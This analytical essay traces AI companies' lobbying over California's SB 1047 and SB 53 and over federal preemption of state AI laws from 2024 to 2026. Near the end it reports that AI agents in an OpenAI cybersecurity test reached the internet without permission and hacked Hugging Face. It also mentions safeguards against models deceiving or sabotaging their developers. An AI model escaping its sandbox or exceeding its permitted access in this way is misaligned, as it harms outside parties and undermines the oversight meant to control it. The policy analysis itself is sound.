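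On July 23, Anthropic (2024) sent the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee a letter headed "SUPPORT IF AMENDED". The company did not support the bill as it stood, but promised to do so if legislators made all of its changes. It said it might or might not support the bill if they made only some.

Anthropic mainly asked that the state not decide what a good safety plan contained. Under its proposal, developers would have to publish a plan and be honest about following it. If a plan that fell short of best practice contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that the field was too young for detailed rules. Its own framework was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities in it when first applying it to a product launch.

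| What Anthropic asked for | What the final bill did |
|---|---|
| No enforcement before harm, except over missing or ignored plans, false statements or imminent catastrophe | Limited penalties in roughly this way, but kept injunctions for any violation |
| Courts to consider the quality of a developer's plan when judging whether it took reasonable care | Adopted |
| No Frontier Model Division, the planned regulator | Adopted, but gave some of its powers to another state agency |
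| No rule requiring uniform public prices for models and computing | Adopted |
| No references to perjury or criminal penalties | Adopted |
| No duty on cloud companies to identify customers | Kept the duty |
| 15 days to report a safety incident | Kept the limit of 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection only for reports of false statements or breaches of the plan, and none for contractors | Kept the broader protection |

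Zeff (2024) reported in the TechCrunch article *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* that amendments to SB 1047 would give the state less power over AI labs and that legislators had taken Anthropic's advice. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog took a similar view in *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*. Wiener told Zeff that the amendments were very reasonable and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry.

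The amendments made the bill less effective at preventing disasters. They removed the planned dedicated regulator, and California could no longer fine a company merely for having a poor safety plan. Instead, a poor plan would count against the company in court after a disaster. That gives developers a real incentive to plan well, but the incentive is weakest for the worst disasters, because a developer cannot pay more than it owns. For the same reason, it is weaker for a small developer than for a rich one, and Anthropic was much less rich than Google. The annual audits partly made up for these changes by giving outsiders a way to discover a neglected plan before anyone was hurt.

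### Whether Anthropic supported the final bill

On August 21, after the Appropriations Committee had amended the bill, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. Amodei, who signed the letter, described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. He thought its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. He expected companies like Anthropic to be able to comply, and he supported requiring developers to be truthful about their safety plans because nothing then stopped them from misleading the public. His remaining concerns included injunctions issued before any harm had occurred and ambiguous rules for auditors.

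Much of the press described Anthropic's position as support. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that the company had announced its support, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks* described cautious backing. Other readers disagreed, pointing out that letters to a California governor customarily carry "support" or "oppose" in the subject line, and that Anthropic's gave only the bill's number and author.

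The omission was probably deliberate, since Anthropic had used such a label a month earlier. Amodei also never asked Newsom to sign the bill. The letter is best read as a favorable assessment that stopped short of an endorsement, which let Anthropic gain some goodwill among people worried about AI risk without openly breaking with the rest of the industry. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year later, it complained about the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. Either its opinion of SB 1047 had fallen, or its support in August 2024 had been weak.

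### OpenAI's letter and Wiener's answer

OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter on the same day, marked "OPPOSE" and signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. He supported developing frontier models safely but wanted the federal government to regulate them. He argued that weapons of mass destruction were a matter of national security and that states would compete with federal agencies for the few people who understood the risks. He also argued that different state laws would slow innovation and that engineers and companies might leave California.

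Anthropic partly agreed. Amodei wrote that such risks might in theory be best handled federally, but he doubted that Congress would act in time. So the two companies disagreed more about whether California should wait for Congress than about who should regulate.

Kwon named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. He said one backed the new US AI Safety Institute, one widened access to research resources, and one funded education about AI. He described none of them as requiring developers to test a model or publish a plan. He also cited President Biden's executive order on AI, which required some reporting by developers, but the Republican Party had already promised to repeal it if it won the November election.

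Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision of the bill. He agreed that Congress would ideally deal with the matter, but said it had not done so. He also argued that leaving California would not help a company, because the bill applied to anyone doing business there. This largely answers the relocation argument, although a company could still have withheld its models from Californians, a possibility Kwon had also raised. Under the bill, Wiener said, large labs would do what they had already committed to doing.

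That overstates the case, since the pledges had not included compulsory audits or damages. But Kwon did not object to those either. He thanked Wiener's staff for several months of discussion but proposed no amendments, so his letter does not show which version of the bill, if any, OpenAI would have accepted.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and the trade groups

Google registered its position on SB 1047 as "oppose unless amended". Meta registered only "concerns", but its objections were stronger than that label suggests. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* quotes letters in which Google warned that California would become one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI, and Meta warned that the bill would deter innovation. Rob Sherman, a privacy executive at Meta, argued that developers would stop publishing models like Llama, which people had downloaded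 more than 300 million times, if they were responsible for everything others did with the code.

Meta had an obvious commercial interest in that argument, but organizations without Meta's business shared some of its concerns. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which all promote open AI, told Wiener that some of the bill's definitions were still vague and that its computing thresholds would become obsolete, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of the data company Databricks, predicted that foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed. Chinese models took the lead even though the bill failed, so the bill cannot have been the decisive factor.

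Microsoft also sent lawmakers a long letter but took little part in the public argument. BSA, a software trade group whose founding members include Microsoft, registered as "oppose unless amended". The Assembly committee's June list shows 19 organizations in outright opposition, none of them among the six frontier developers. They include the trade groups TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, as well as the Flasher Barricade Association, which represents traffic-control firms. Some of this opposition clearly came from a general business dislike of liability and had little to do with competition in AI.

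The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose corporate partners include Google, argued that the bill would entrench the largest developers by favoring their models, and models derived from them, over new ones. If so, Google was resisting a law that would have protected it from competitors, which is the opposite of what the usual theory of regulatory capture predicts. Either Google expected little protection, or it thought the liability would cost more than the protection was worth.

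The California Chamber of Commerce was more successful with a technical objection to the exemption for harmless models, which required a developer to show that its model was harmless before training it. The Assembly committee agreed that this was confusing and proposed removing the exemption, which would subject every covered model to the full duties.

### The employees' letter and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the amended text 30 to 9 the next day, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

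Some of the companies' current and former employees supported the bill. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both worked at OpenAI, wrote to Newsom and legislative leaders on August 23 in the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024). They accused OpenAI of scaremongering and praised Anthropic for stating specific concerns and proposing changes. On September 9, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton, the Turing Award winner who had left Google, and Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI. The signatories wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test their most powerful models for severe harms.

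The signatories were self-selected and made up a tiny share of the companies' workforces, so their statement does not show what most employees thought. It does show that some well-informed people inside companies opposed to the bill considered its central duty practical. This disagreement within companies makes it harder to infer a company's beliefs about risk from its lobbying.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He objected in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in high-risk settings, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The California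 Chamber of Commerce had likewise wanted the state to regulate risky applications instead of the technology. But Newsom's warning about smaller models would support a broader law, which the companies had not requested.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had not raised these criticisms while there was time to amend it. Newsom had warned an audience in May against overregulating and chasing "a shiny object", so he may have been skeptical early on. How much the companies' lobbying influenced him is unclear. After the veto, Newsom convened experts whose recommendations shaped SB 53.

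### Where the explanations struggle

Elon Musk's support for the bill is the hardest to explain by business model. On August 26 he posted on X that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill. xAI was building a computing cluster large enough to train a covered model and had no published safety framework, so it would have had to do more to prepare than OpenAI or Google. xAI's head of legal, Rob Keele, also signed the employees' statement in September.

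Musk had warned about AI for years, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all labs to pause training the most powerful systems for six months. But he incorporated xAI that same month, and a pause would have helped a newcomer catch up. Three weeks before he endorsed SB 1047, he sued OpenAI and Altman for the second time that year, so hostility toward them is also a plausible motive. A liability rule would have exposed OpenAI, with its many users, far more than xAI. The endorsement also took only one post, and xAI was less likely ever to have to comply because Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress from California were already urging a veto.

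Anthropic's resistance to the bill in July counts against the view that it wanted the law as a weapon against competitors. It asked legislators to delete the duties on cloud companies, which would have burdened Google and Microsoft. It also proposed that responsibility for a modified model pass to anyone who spent $10 million or 10% of the original training cost, whichever was greater, on modifying it. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that was about a third of the spending the existing threshold implied, so Meta would have been free of responsibility sooner. However, Google was also an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers, and the pricing rule Anthropic wanted to delete would have applied to Anthropic too. Anthropic also wanted to keep shared liability for misuse, which would have been hardest on Meta because it released its models' weights openly.

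The July letter is also hard to explain as a matter of conviction. Anthropic wrote in August that serious misuse might be possible within one to three years, yet in July it had asked for narrower whistleblower protection and five times as long to report an incident. Both changes would have reduced outside checks on Anthropic itself. It gave reasons, such as that employees might leak trade secrets or that a short deadline could distract people handling an emergency, but any regulated company could have given the same ones. Anthropic was at least unusually open about its requests. Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about the whistleblower provisions in their letters, according to The Markup.

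OpenAI's opposition is harder to reconcile with what it had said the year before. In May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing and testing requirements for the most capable models. He was talking about a federal agency, so opposing a state bill did not directly contradict him. But SB 1047 would not have required a license, and OpenAI already had the kind of framework the bill would have made compulsory. If OpenAI had wanted to raise rivals' costs, it could have backed the protocol requirement, which would have forced Meta and xAI to catch up. It could also have left the opposition to trade groups and avoided a public quarrel with former employees if its main concern had been its reputation.

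A simpler explanation for OpenAI's opposition is its exposure to liability, since ChatGPT had more users than any competing chatbot. But Kwon never mentions liability in his letter, so this is a guess. OpenAI's requests to the federal government from 2025 onward are better evidence of what it wanted in place of state law.

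## California's SB 53 in 2025

SB 53 dropped the parts of SB 1047 that could have cost developers the most. It created no new liability for harm, and the final version no longer required audits. The remaining requirements were close to what the large developers had already promised to do, so complying would cost each of them a similar and fairly small amount. Compliance costs therefore explain much less of the split over SB 53 than of the one over SB 1047.

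Wiener based the bill on a report by the working group Newsom set up after his veto. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In June 2025 they recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", in which companies choose and disclose their own safety practices and outsiders check them.

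### What the law requires

The law has two tiers of developers, according to the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, counted five companies above both thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

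Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside evaluators. It must also cover models that the developer uses only internally. The law sets no standard for any of this, so a developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so. A developer that changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

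With each new frontier model, a large developer also has to publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's emergency office a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Both summaries cover the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. An incident counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

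Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. They must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks.

The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in about $1 million in revenue every 16 minutes. A public finding that such a company had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine.

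### What legislators cut at the end

SB 53 was considerably stricter in July 2025, before amendments weakened it in late August and again on September 5, a week before the final votes.

| Provision | Before the late amendments | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Compulsory from 2030 | None |
| Revenue line for large developers | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
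| Theft of or tampering with model weights | Reportable if it could lead to safety risks | Reportable only if someone is injured or killed |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Only employees who work on critical safety risks |
| Risk assessments of internally used models | Public | Confidential summary to the state |
| Power to update who is covered | Attorney general | Legislature, with advice from a state agency |

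One late change made the bill stricter by lowering the death threshold for a catastrophe from 100 to 50. Removing the audits weakened the bill most, because they were the main means of verification in the "trust but verify" approach. The whistleblower change weakened verification further. The committee noted that the new provisions would not protect outside testers and auditors, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized the late narrowing of who qualified. Developers may also redact trade secrets from their frameworks, and the state has no power to see what they removed. SB 1047 would have given the attorney general that access.

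Wiener's office would not say who had requested which of these changes, so outsiders cannot tell from the amendments what each company wanted. Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics. He said that Anthropic had provided technical assistance and that Wiener had talked with the trade group TechNet. Politico reported that OpenAI also appeared to have had input.

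SB 53 looks a lot like the bill Anthropic asked for in July 2024. It gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, leaves contractors out of the whistleblower provisions, creates no new regulator and puts no duties on cloud companies. But it has no equivalent of the shared liability Anthropic proposed.

### How much the bill added to the pledges

By the end of August 2025, all five companies had published the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul. Anthropic wrote to the legislature that the bill would formalize what Anthropic and many other developers already did. It named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as examples, but not Meta or xAI, whose frameworks were newer. Amodei told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that Anthropic already did the testing and disclosure the bill called for.

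The incident reports and quarterly summaries went beyond the pledges, as did a requirement that large developers let employees report dangers anonymously and give them monthly updates on the company's response. A small team could probably handle this work, and its cost would hardly grow with sales. In the support rule, the cost to each large developer (c) and the business it could expect to win from rivals (g) were therefore both small.

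Under SB 53, Anthropic and OpenAI can still lower their safeguards in response to a competitor, as both had reserved the right to do, but they now have to announce the change and explain why.

### Anthropic's endorsement and the other companies' silence

Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, three days after the last cuts. It argued that without a law, competition could push developers to reduce their safety and disclosure programs. A company might argue this because it distrusts its competitors or because it wants them held to its own practices.

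Anthropic also said that the law should go further. It warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, and it wanted developers to disclose more about their tests and regulators to be able to update the rules. Legislators had just taken a limited version of that power away from the attorney general. Because these changes would have added to Anthropic's own obligations, its support for them is some evidence of conviction. But the company did not ask legislators to restore the audits or add the liability it had proposed a year earlier, and asking for more in a blog post carried little risk once the text was nearly final. The endorsement also earned Anthropic public praise from Wiener, who called the company a "courageous and steadfast champion" of responsible innovation.

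No other frontier developer appears on the committee's list of registered positions. Musk had backed the much stricter SB 1047, but xAI registered no position on SB 53. That would make sense if Musk had supported SB 1047 mainly for the liability it would have imposed on OpenAI, although he may just have been less interested in a weaker bill.

Google took no public position on the bill, according to the San Francisco Public Press, but two trade groups with ties to it did. The Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which also represents Meta, registered as "oppose unless amended". In a joint letter with TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, the association asked for 60 days to correct violations before any penalty and objected to whistleblower rules that applied to only one industry. The groups also wanted the bill to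 exempt developers from duties for models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified. Meta would have benefited most from that clause because it had released more of its models openly than Google had.

After Newsom signed the bill on September 29, Meta spokesperson Christopher Sgro called the law "a positive step" toward balanced AI regulation (Fortune, 2025). But Meta had set up a super PAC in California to back candidates friendlier to the industry, so Sgro's remark is weak evidence that the company had wanted the law.

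### What OpenAI asked the governor for

Reports differ on whether OpenAI and Meta publicly opposed SB 53. GovTech described the two companies as among the bill's largest and most vocal opponents. IAPP, citing Politico, found no public opposition from either company and attributed the resistance to technology lobbying groups.

The best evidence is a letter that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, sent to Newsom on August 11, titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). Lehane asks California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it has signed a "parallel regulatory framework", such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or has made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. He does not mention SB 53 or ask for a veto. He also says that OpenAI intends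 to sign the European code and has committed to federal testing of its models.

OpenAI would therefore have counted as compliant from the first day. California could not have penalized it for breaking its own safety framework, and the public would have lost its legal right to see one. Senator Scott Wiener's office pointed out that European disclosures go privately to a government agency, whereas SB 53 requires developers to post theirs publicly. OpenAI did not formally oppose SB 53, so "vocal opponent" is too strong a description. But "no public opposition" omits the most important part of the letter, the request for an exemption that would have made the bill almost meaningless for OpenAI.

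The exemption would have given OpenAI little advantage over its competitors. Anthropic would also have qualified, because it had signed a testing agreement with the same federal body in August 2024. Meta had refused to sign the European code in July 2025, but it could have sought a federal agreement. Lehane also asked the state to exempt smaller developers, and OpenAI (2025) explained in a post the next day that large firms could absorb compliance costs that "early-stage teams often cannot". A company trying to protect itself from new entrants would probably not have requested that second exemption.

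Lehane's stated reason was that overlapping rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones ignored them. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, argued that the company had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation and suspected that its real aim was to "make the number of bills go down", according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. That aim would fit a company defending its freedom to operate, whether or not it disliked anything in SB 53. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, openly shared a similar concern. He conceded that SB 53 took some account of start-ups' needs, but thought its biggest danger was the precedent of states leading on AI.

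The final bill gave OpenAI part of what it wanted. The emergency office may instead accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict as SB 53. An agreement with an agency or compliance with the European code does not qualify. After the signing, OpenAI praised the law for creating a path toward "harmonization with the federal government".

OpenAI's private conduct is harder to assess. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, wrote that OpenAI had served him with a subpoena while the bill was still before the legislature. He said the subpoena demanded his private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees, and he accused the company of using its court fight with Musk to intimidate critics. Jason Kwon of OpenAI replied that Encode had intervened in that case on Musk's side and that OpenAI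 wanted to know who was funding it. Encode's intervention gave OpenAI a reason to ask about Musk's money, but a much weaker reason to ask about a state bill.

### The capture charge against Anthropic

Two weeks after the signing, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fear of AI. Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

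Amodei published a reply a week later. He wrote that Anthropic preferred a national standard to state laws but did not want to wait for Congress. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue and argued that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers.

Amodei was nearly right about the exemption. A start-up has no duties under SB 53 if it builds products on someone else's model or trains one below the computing threshold. A start-up that trains a model above the threshold has the lighter duties, but if it can pay for the training, it can afford to publish the model's release date and intended uses. The argument about customers is less convincing, because start-ups that train their own frontier models are Anthropic's competitors.

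The law could still hurt a start-up whose revenue grows past the threshold. Brookings reported that some observers worried companies would hold back to stay under the thresholds. But full compliance would have to cost $5 million a year to take even 1% of revenue from a company that had just passed the revenue threshold, which seems high for duties that consist mostly of writing and reporting.

The industry's trade groups complained that the bill required too little of small developers. Their joint letter argued that it should target risky models regardless of company size, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small firm with a powerful model. Their objection had some merit, because Safe Superintelligence, a start-up valued at $32 billion in 2025 without having released a product, would not have had to publish a safety framework. If Anthropic had wanted to keep newcomers out, it could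 have joined the trade groups in asking for wider coverage. Instead, it praised the exemption for small developers, and Amodei told KQED a month before Sacks's post that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" it.

SB 53's full duties fell on five companies. Anthropic was much smaller than Google, Meta or OpenAI in 2025, so similar compliance costs took a larger share of its revenue. That makes the law a poor way for Anthropic to raise its rivals' costs. The bill's history also does not support the claim that Anthropic was principally responsible for state regulation. Wiener began working on frontier safety in 2024 with a bill that Anthropic initially declined to support, and most of the roughly 1,000 AI bills before state legislatures in 2025 had nothing to do with frontier safety.

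Regulatory capture better describes what happened to the bill in its last weeks. The cuts to audits, penalties and whistleblower protection helped all five large developers, and Anthropic and TechNet both took part in talks with Wiener's office. Sacks did not complain about that. Critics could add that Cuéllar, who had helped lead the governor's working group, has since joined Anthropic. However, the group had recommended independent evaluation, which the final bill did not require. Anthropic could still have backed a mild law in the hope that stricter ones would follow and cost its competitors more.

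### Compliance since January 2026

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Anthropic had published its compliance plan on December 19, as Bloomberg Law reported.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, made the first prominent accusation that a developer had broken the law. It said OpenAI had done so by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, and that its framework called for special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. The Midas Project said OpenAI had not put them in place.

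OpenAI answered that these safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently over long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that its framework was ambiguous on this point and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy. Calvin replied that he did not find the text ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. The dispute exposes a weakness in making companies follow rules they write themselves, because violations of a vague framework are harder to detect.

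A more serious failure followed in the summer. OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in an internal cybersecurity test had reached the internet without permission and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the governor's emergency office said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone is hurt or killed. It counts deception by a model only if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

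The stricter draft of July 2025 might not have covered the hack either, since its broader wording concerned stealing a model's own weights or tampering with them. Wiener, who was running for Congress, said SB 1047 would have covered it. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation.

At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had argued that the state had no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The first official summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027, and they will be anonymous. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie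 Endowment report on implementing the law, concluded that California still needs stronger independent assessment and fuller reporting of serious incidents. California has begun to strengthen independent assessment through new laws that set standards for outside audits of AI, which CBS News covered in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* noted that OpenAI had a narrow set of incidents in mind, in which a model gets past another organization's security and compromises its confidential information. Calvin welcomed the request but found it "a little funny" that OpenAI now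 described itself as a supporter of SB 53.

OpenAI now faced the same suspicion Sacks had directed at Anthropic. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the new rules could create a "moat" by burdening smaller developers. He also thought the protections might be necessary. Most of those developers would be exempt as long as the $500 million threshold stayed in place.

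The hack gave OpenAI new evidence about risk and a damaged reputation to repair. The company also said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, so it had already taken on much of the burden that it was asking the state to impose on its competitors.

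## Federal proposals to override state AI laws, 2025 to mid-2026

While California was drafting SB 53, several of the companies it would cover were asking the federal government to stop states from passing such laws. This is usually called preemption, a term that covers three quite different requests. Congress could remove state rules without replacing them. It could replace them with a weaker federal rule, which would give companies much of the same relief. Or it could replace them with a stronger one, so that companies would accept heavier duties in exchange for dealing with a single regulator.

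Telling these requests apart requires comparing the federal proposal with state law on the same subject. A federal law that struck down SB 53 and protected children from chatbots might be a good law, but it would leave catastrophic risk without any rule. The comparison also changes as state laws take effect. In March 2025 no state had a frontier safety law in force, so companies were mostly seeking relief from bills. Since January 2026 they have been seeking relief from SB 53 and from any stricter laws states might pass next.

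### What the companies asked for in March 2025

Early in 2025 the Trump administration, which had made clear that it disliked regulation, invited comments on a planned "AI Action Plan". The companies were all responding to the same request.

OpenAI (2025) proposed that AI companies work with the Department of Commerce "on a purely voluntary and optional basis", letting the government test their models and keeping it informed about risks. In return, they would get an easier path to government contracts, intelligence about threats, and protection from state laws on the security of frontier models. Chris Lehane, who signed the submission, gave SB 1047 as his example of such a law, although Newsom had vetoed it more than five months earlier. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in the states that year, and acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override them.

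The bargain would have required very little of OpenAI. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, pointed out that most of the leading developers, including OpenAI, had already volunteered for government testing under President Biden. Because the program would be voluntary, OpenAI was asking the federal government to remove state rules without replacing them.

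Lehane argued that state laws would help China because they are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. A federal law would have the same weakness, so his point is an argument against regulating American developers at all rather than a reason to prefer Congress to the states.

Google asked the administration to support preemption of state laws that affect frontier models in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). It wanted a "unified national framework" focused on national security, but did not specify what developers would have to do under it. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes Google's view that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". Adopting that view would have made the framework weaker than SB 1047, but not necessarily weaker than SB 53,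 which also created no liability for harm.

Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reported that Meta asked for preemption of state laws that conflicted with "the Administration's pro-innovation agenda". Meta also complained that differing state rules raised compliance costs, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. But most of its submission defended open models, above all against export controls, and its priorities closely matched its business at the time.

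Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention preemption. Anthropic (2025) asked the administration to preserve the US AI Safety Institute and to build up the government's ability to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic. It wrote that developers should have to test for national security risks if there was evidence that the risks were critical, but that the government first needed to be able to produce and judge that evidence. Platformer noticed that Anthropic's submission used the word "safety" only in connection with the institute. The company evidently chose its words for an administration that disliked talk of AI safety.

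The trade group TechNet went further than most of its members by suggesting a moratorium on state legislation about frontier model development until the country had national standards. Its members included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive publicly attacked a similar proposal.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the ban covered state laws that limited, restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, but exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy. Congress had overridden state rules before, for example on trucking in 1994 and food labels in 1990, but in those cases it had supplied national rules. Jay Obernolte,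 a California Republican who promoted the moratorium in the House, had said in February, "We can't preempt something with nothing."

Budget bills can pass the Senate by simple majority, but only if each provision has a real effect on the budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore tied the moratorium to $500 million in new broadband grants. A state that took any of this money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws, or risk losing its share of an existing $42.5 billion program as well. The pressure would have been greatest on poor rural states. Montana's share of the existing program equaled 22% of its state budget, compared with 0.3% for New York. California and New York, the states closest to passing frontier safety laws, could most easily have refused the money.

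OpenAI publicly supported preemption but did not quite endorse the moratorium. Altman said on a podcast that he still favored some regulation but that a patchwork of state rules "would probably be a real mess", and Lehane posted in support of preemption. American Edge, a lobbying group that Meta had funded with tens of millions of dollars, spent at least $1 million on ads supporting the moratorium.

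Google and Microsoft were quieter. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*, summarizing a Financial Times report, said that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the Senate to adopt the moratorium. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) described the moratorium as the top priority of major technology companies, naming Microsoft and Meta. Microsoft had not mentioned preemption in its March submission, however, and had a reputation for being friendlier to regulation than its competitors. An unnamed lobbyist told Obsolete that the large companies all wanted the moratorium but did not ask for it directly for fear of looking greedy. One anonymous lobbyist is weak evidence, but the account fits Microsoft's behavior well.

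Musk's position is unknown. A consultant to the moratorium's opponents told Obsolete that people were trying to get Musk to comment on it, but that his recent falling-out with the administration meant his help could backfire.

Dario Amodei opposed the moratorium in the New York Times in June. As The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reported, he called it "far too blunt an instrument" and warned that it would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. He wanted a federal transparency standard requiring developers to publish how they test their models and what they do about the risks. He thought state laws should be just as narrow, and that the federal standard could eventually supersede them. This standard would have required roughly what Anthropic already did, without the shared liability for inadequate safety plans that the company had proposed to California a year earlier.

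Opposing the moratorium put Anthropic at odds with the White House and most of its industry, and the company gave up possible relief from state rules that would have applied to it too. But when Amodei wrote his op-ed, many insiders expected the Senate's parliamentarian to rule the moratorium out of order, so opposing it looked less risky than it later became. The parliamentarian surprised them by allowing it. The op-ed also probably pleased Anthropic's staff. It is decent evidence of conviction, though a company that cared mainly about its reputation might have published the same thing.

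The moratorium failed after Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew from a compromise that would have shortened it to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and on the use of people's likenesses. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* identifies Thom Tillis as the only senator who voted to keep it, so Cruz voted against his own proposal. The margin therefore exaggerates senators' opposition to the moratorium.

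Forty state attorneys general, more than 140 civil society groups and several Republican governors had objected to the proposal, and Blackburn was concerned about children and performers. Quartz attributed the defeat to hardline conservatives and to AI companies like Anthropic, which gives Anthropic too much credit. Anthropic probably contributed mainly by showing senators that the industry was divided.

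### From the defense bill to the White House framework

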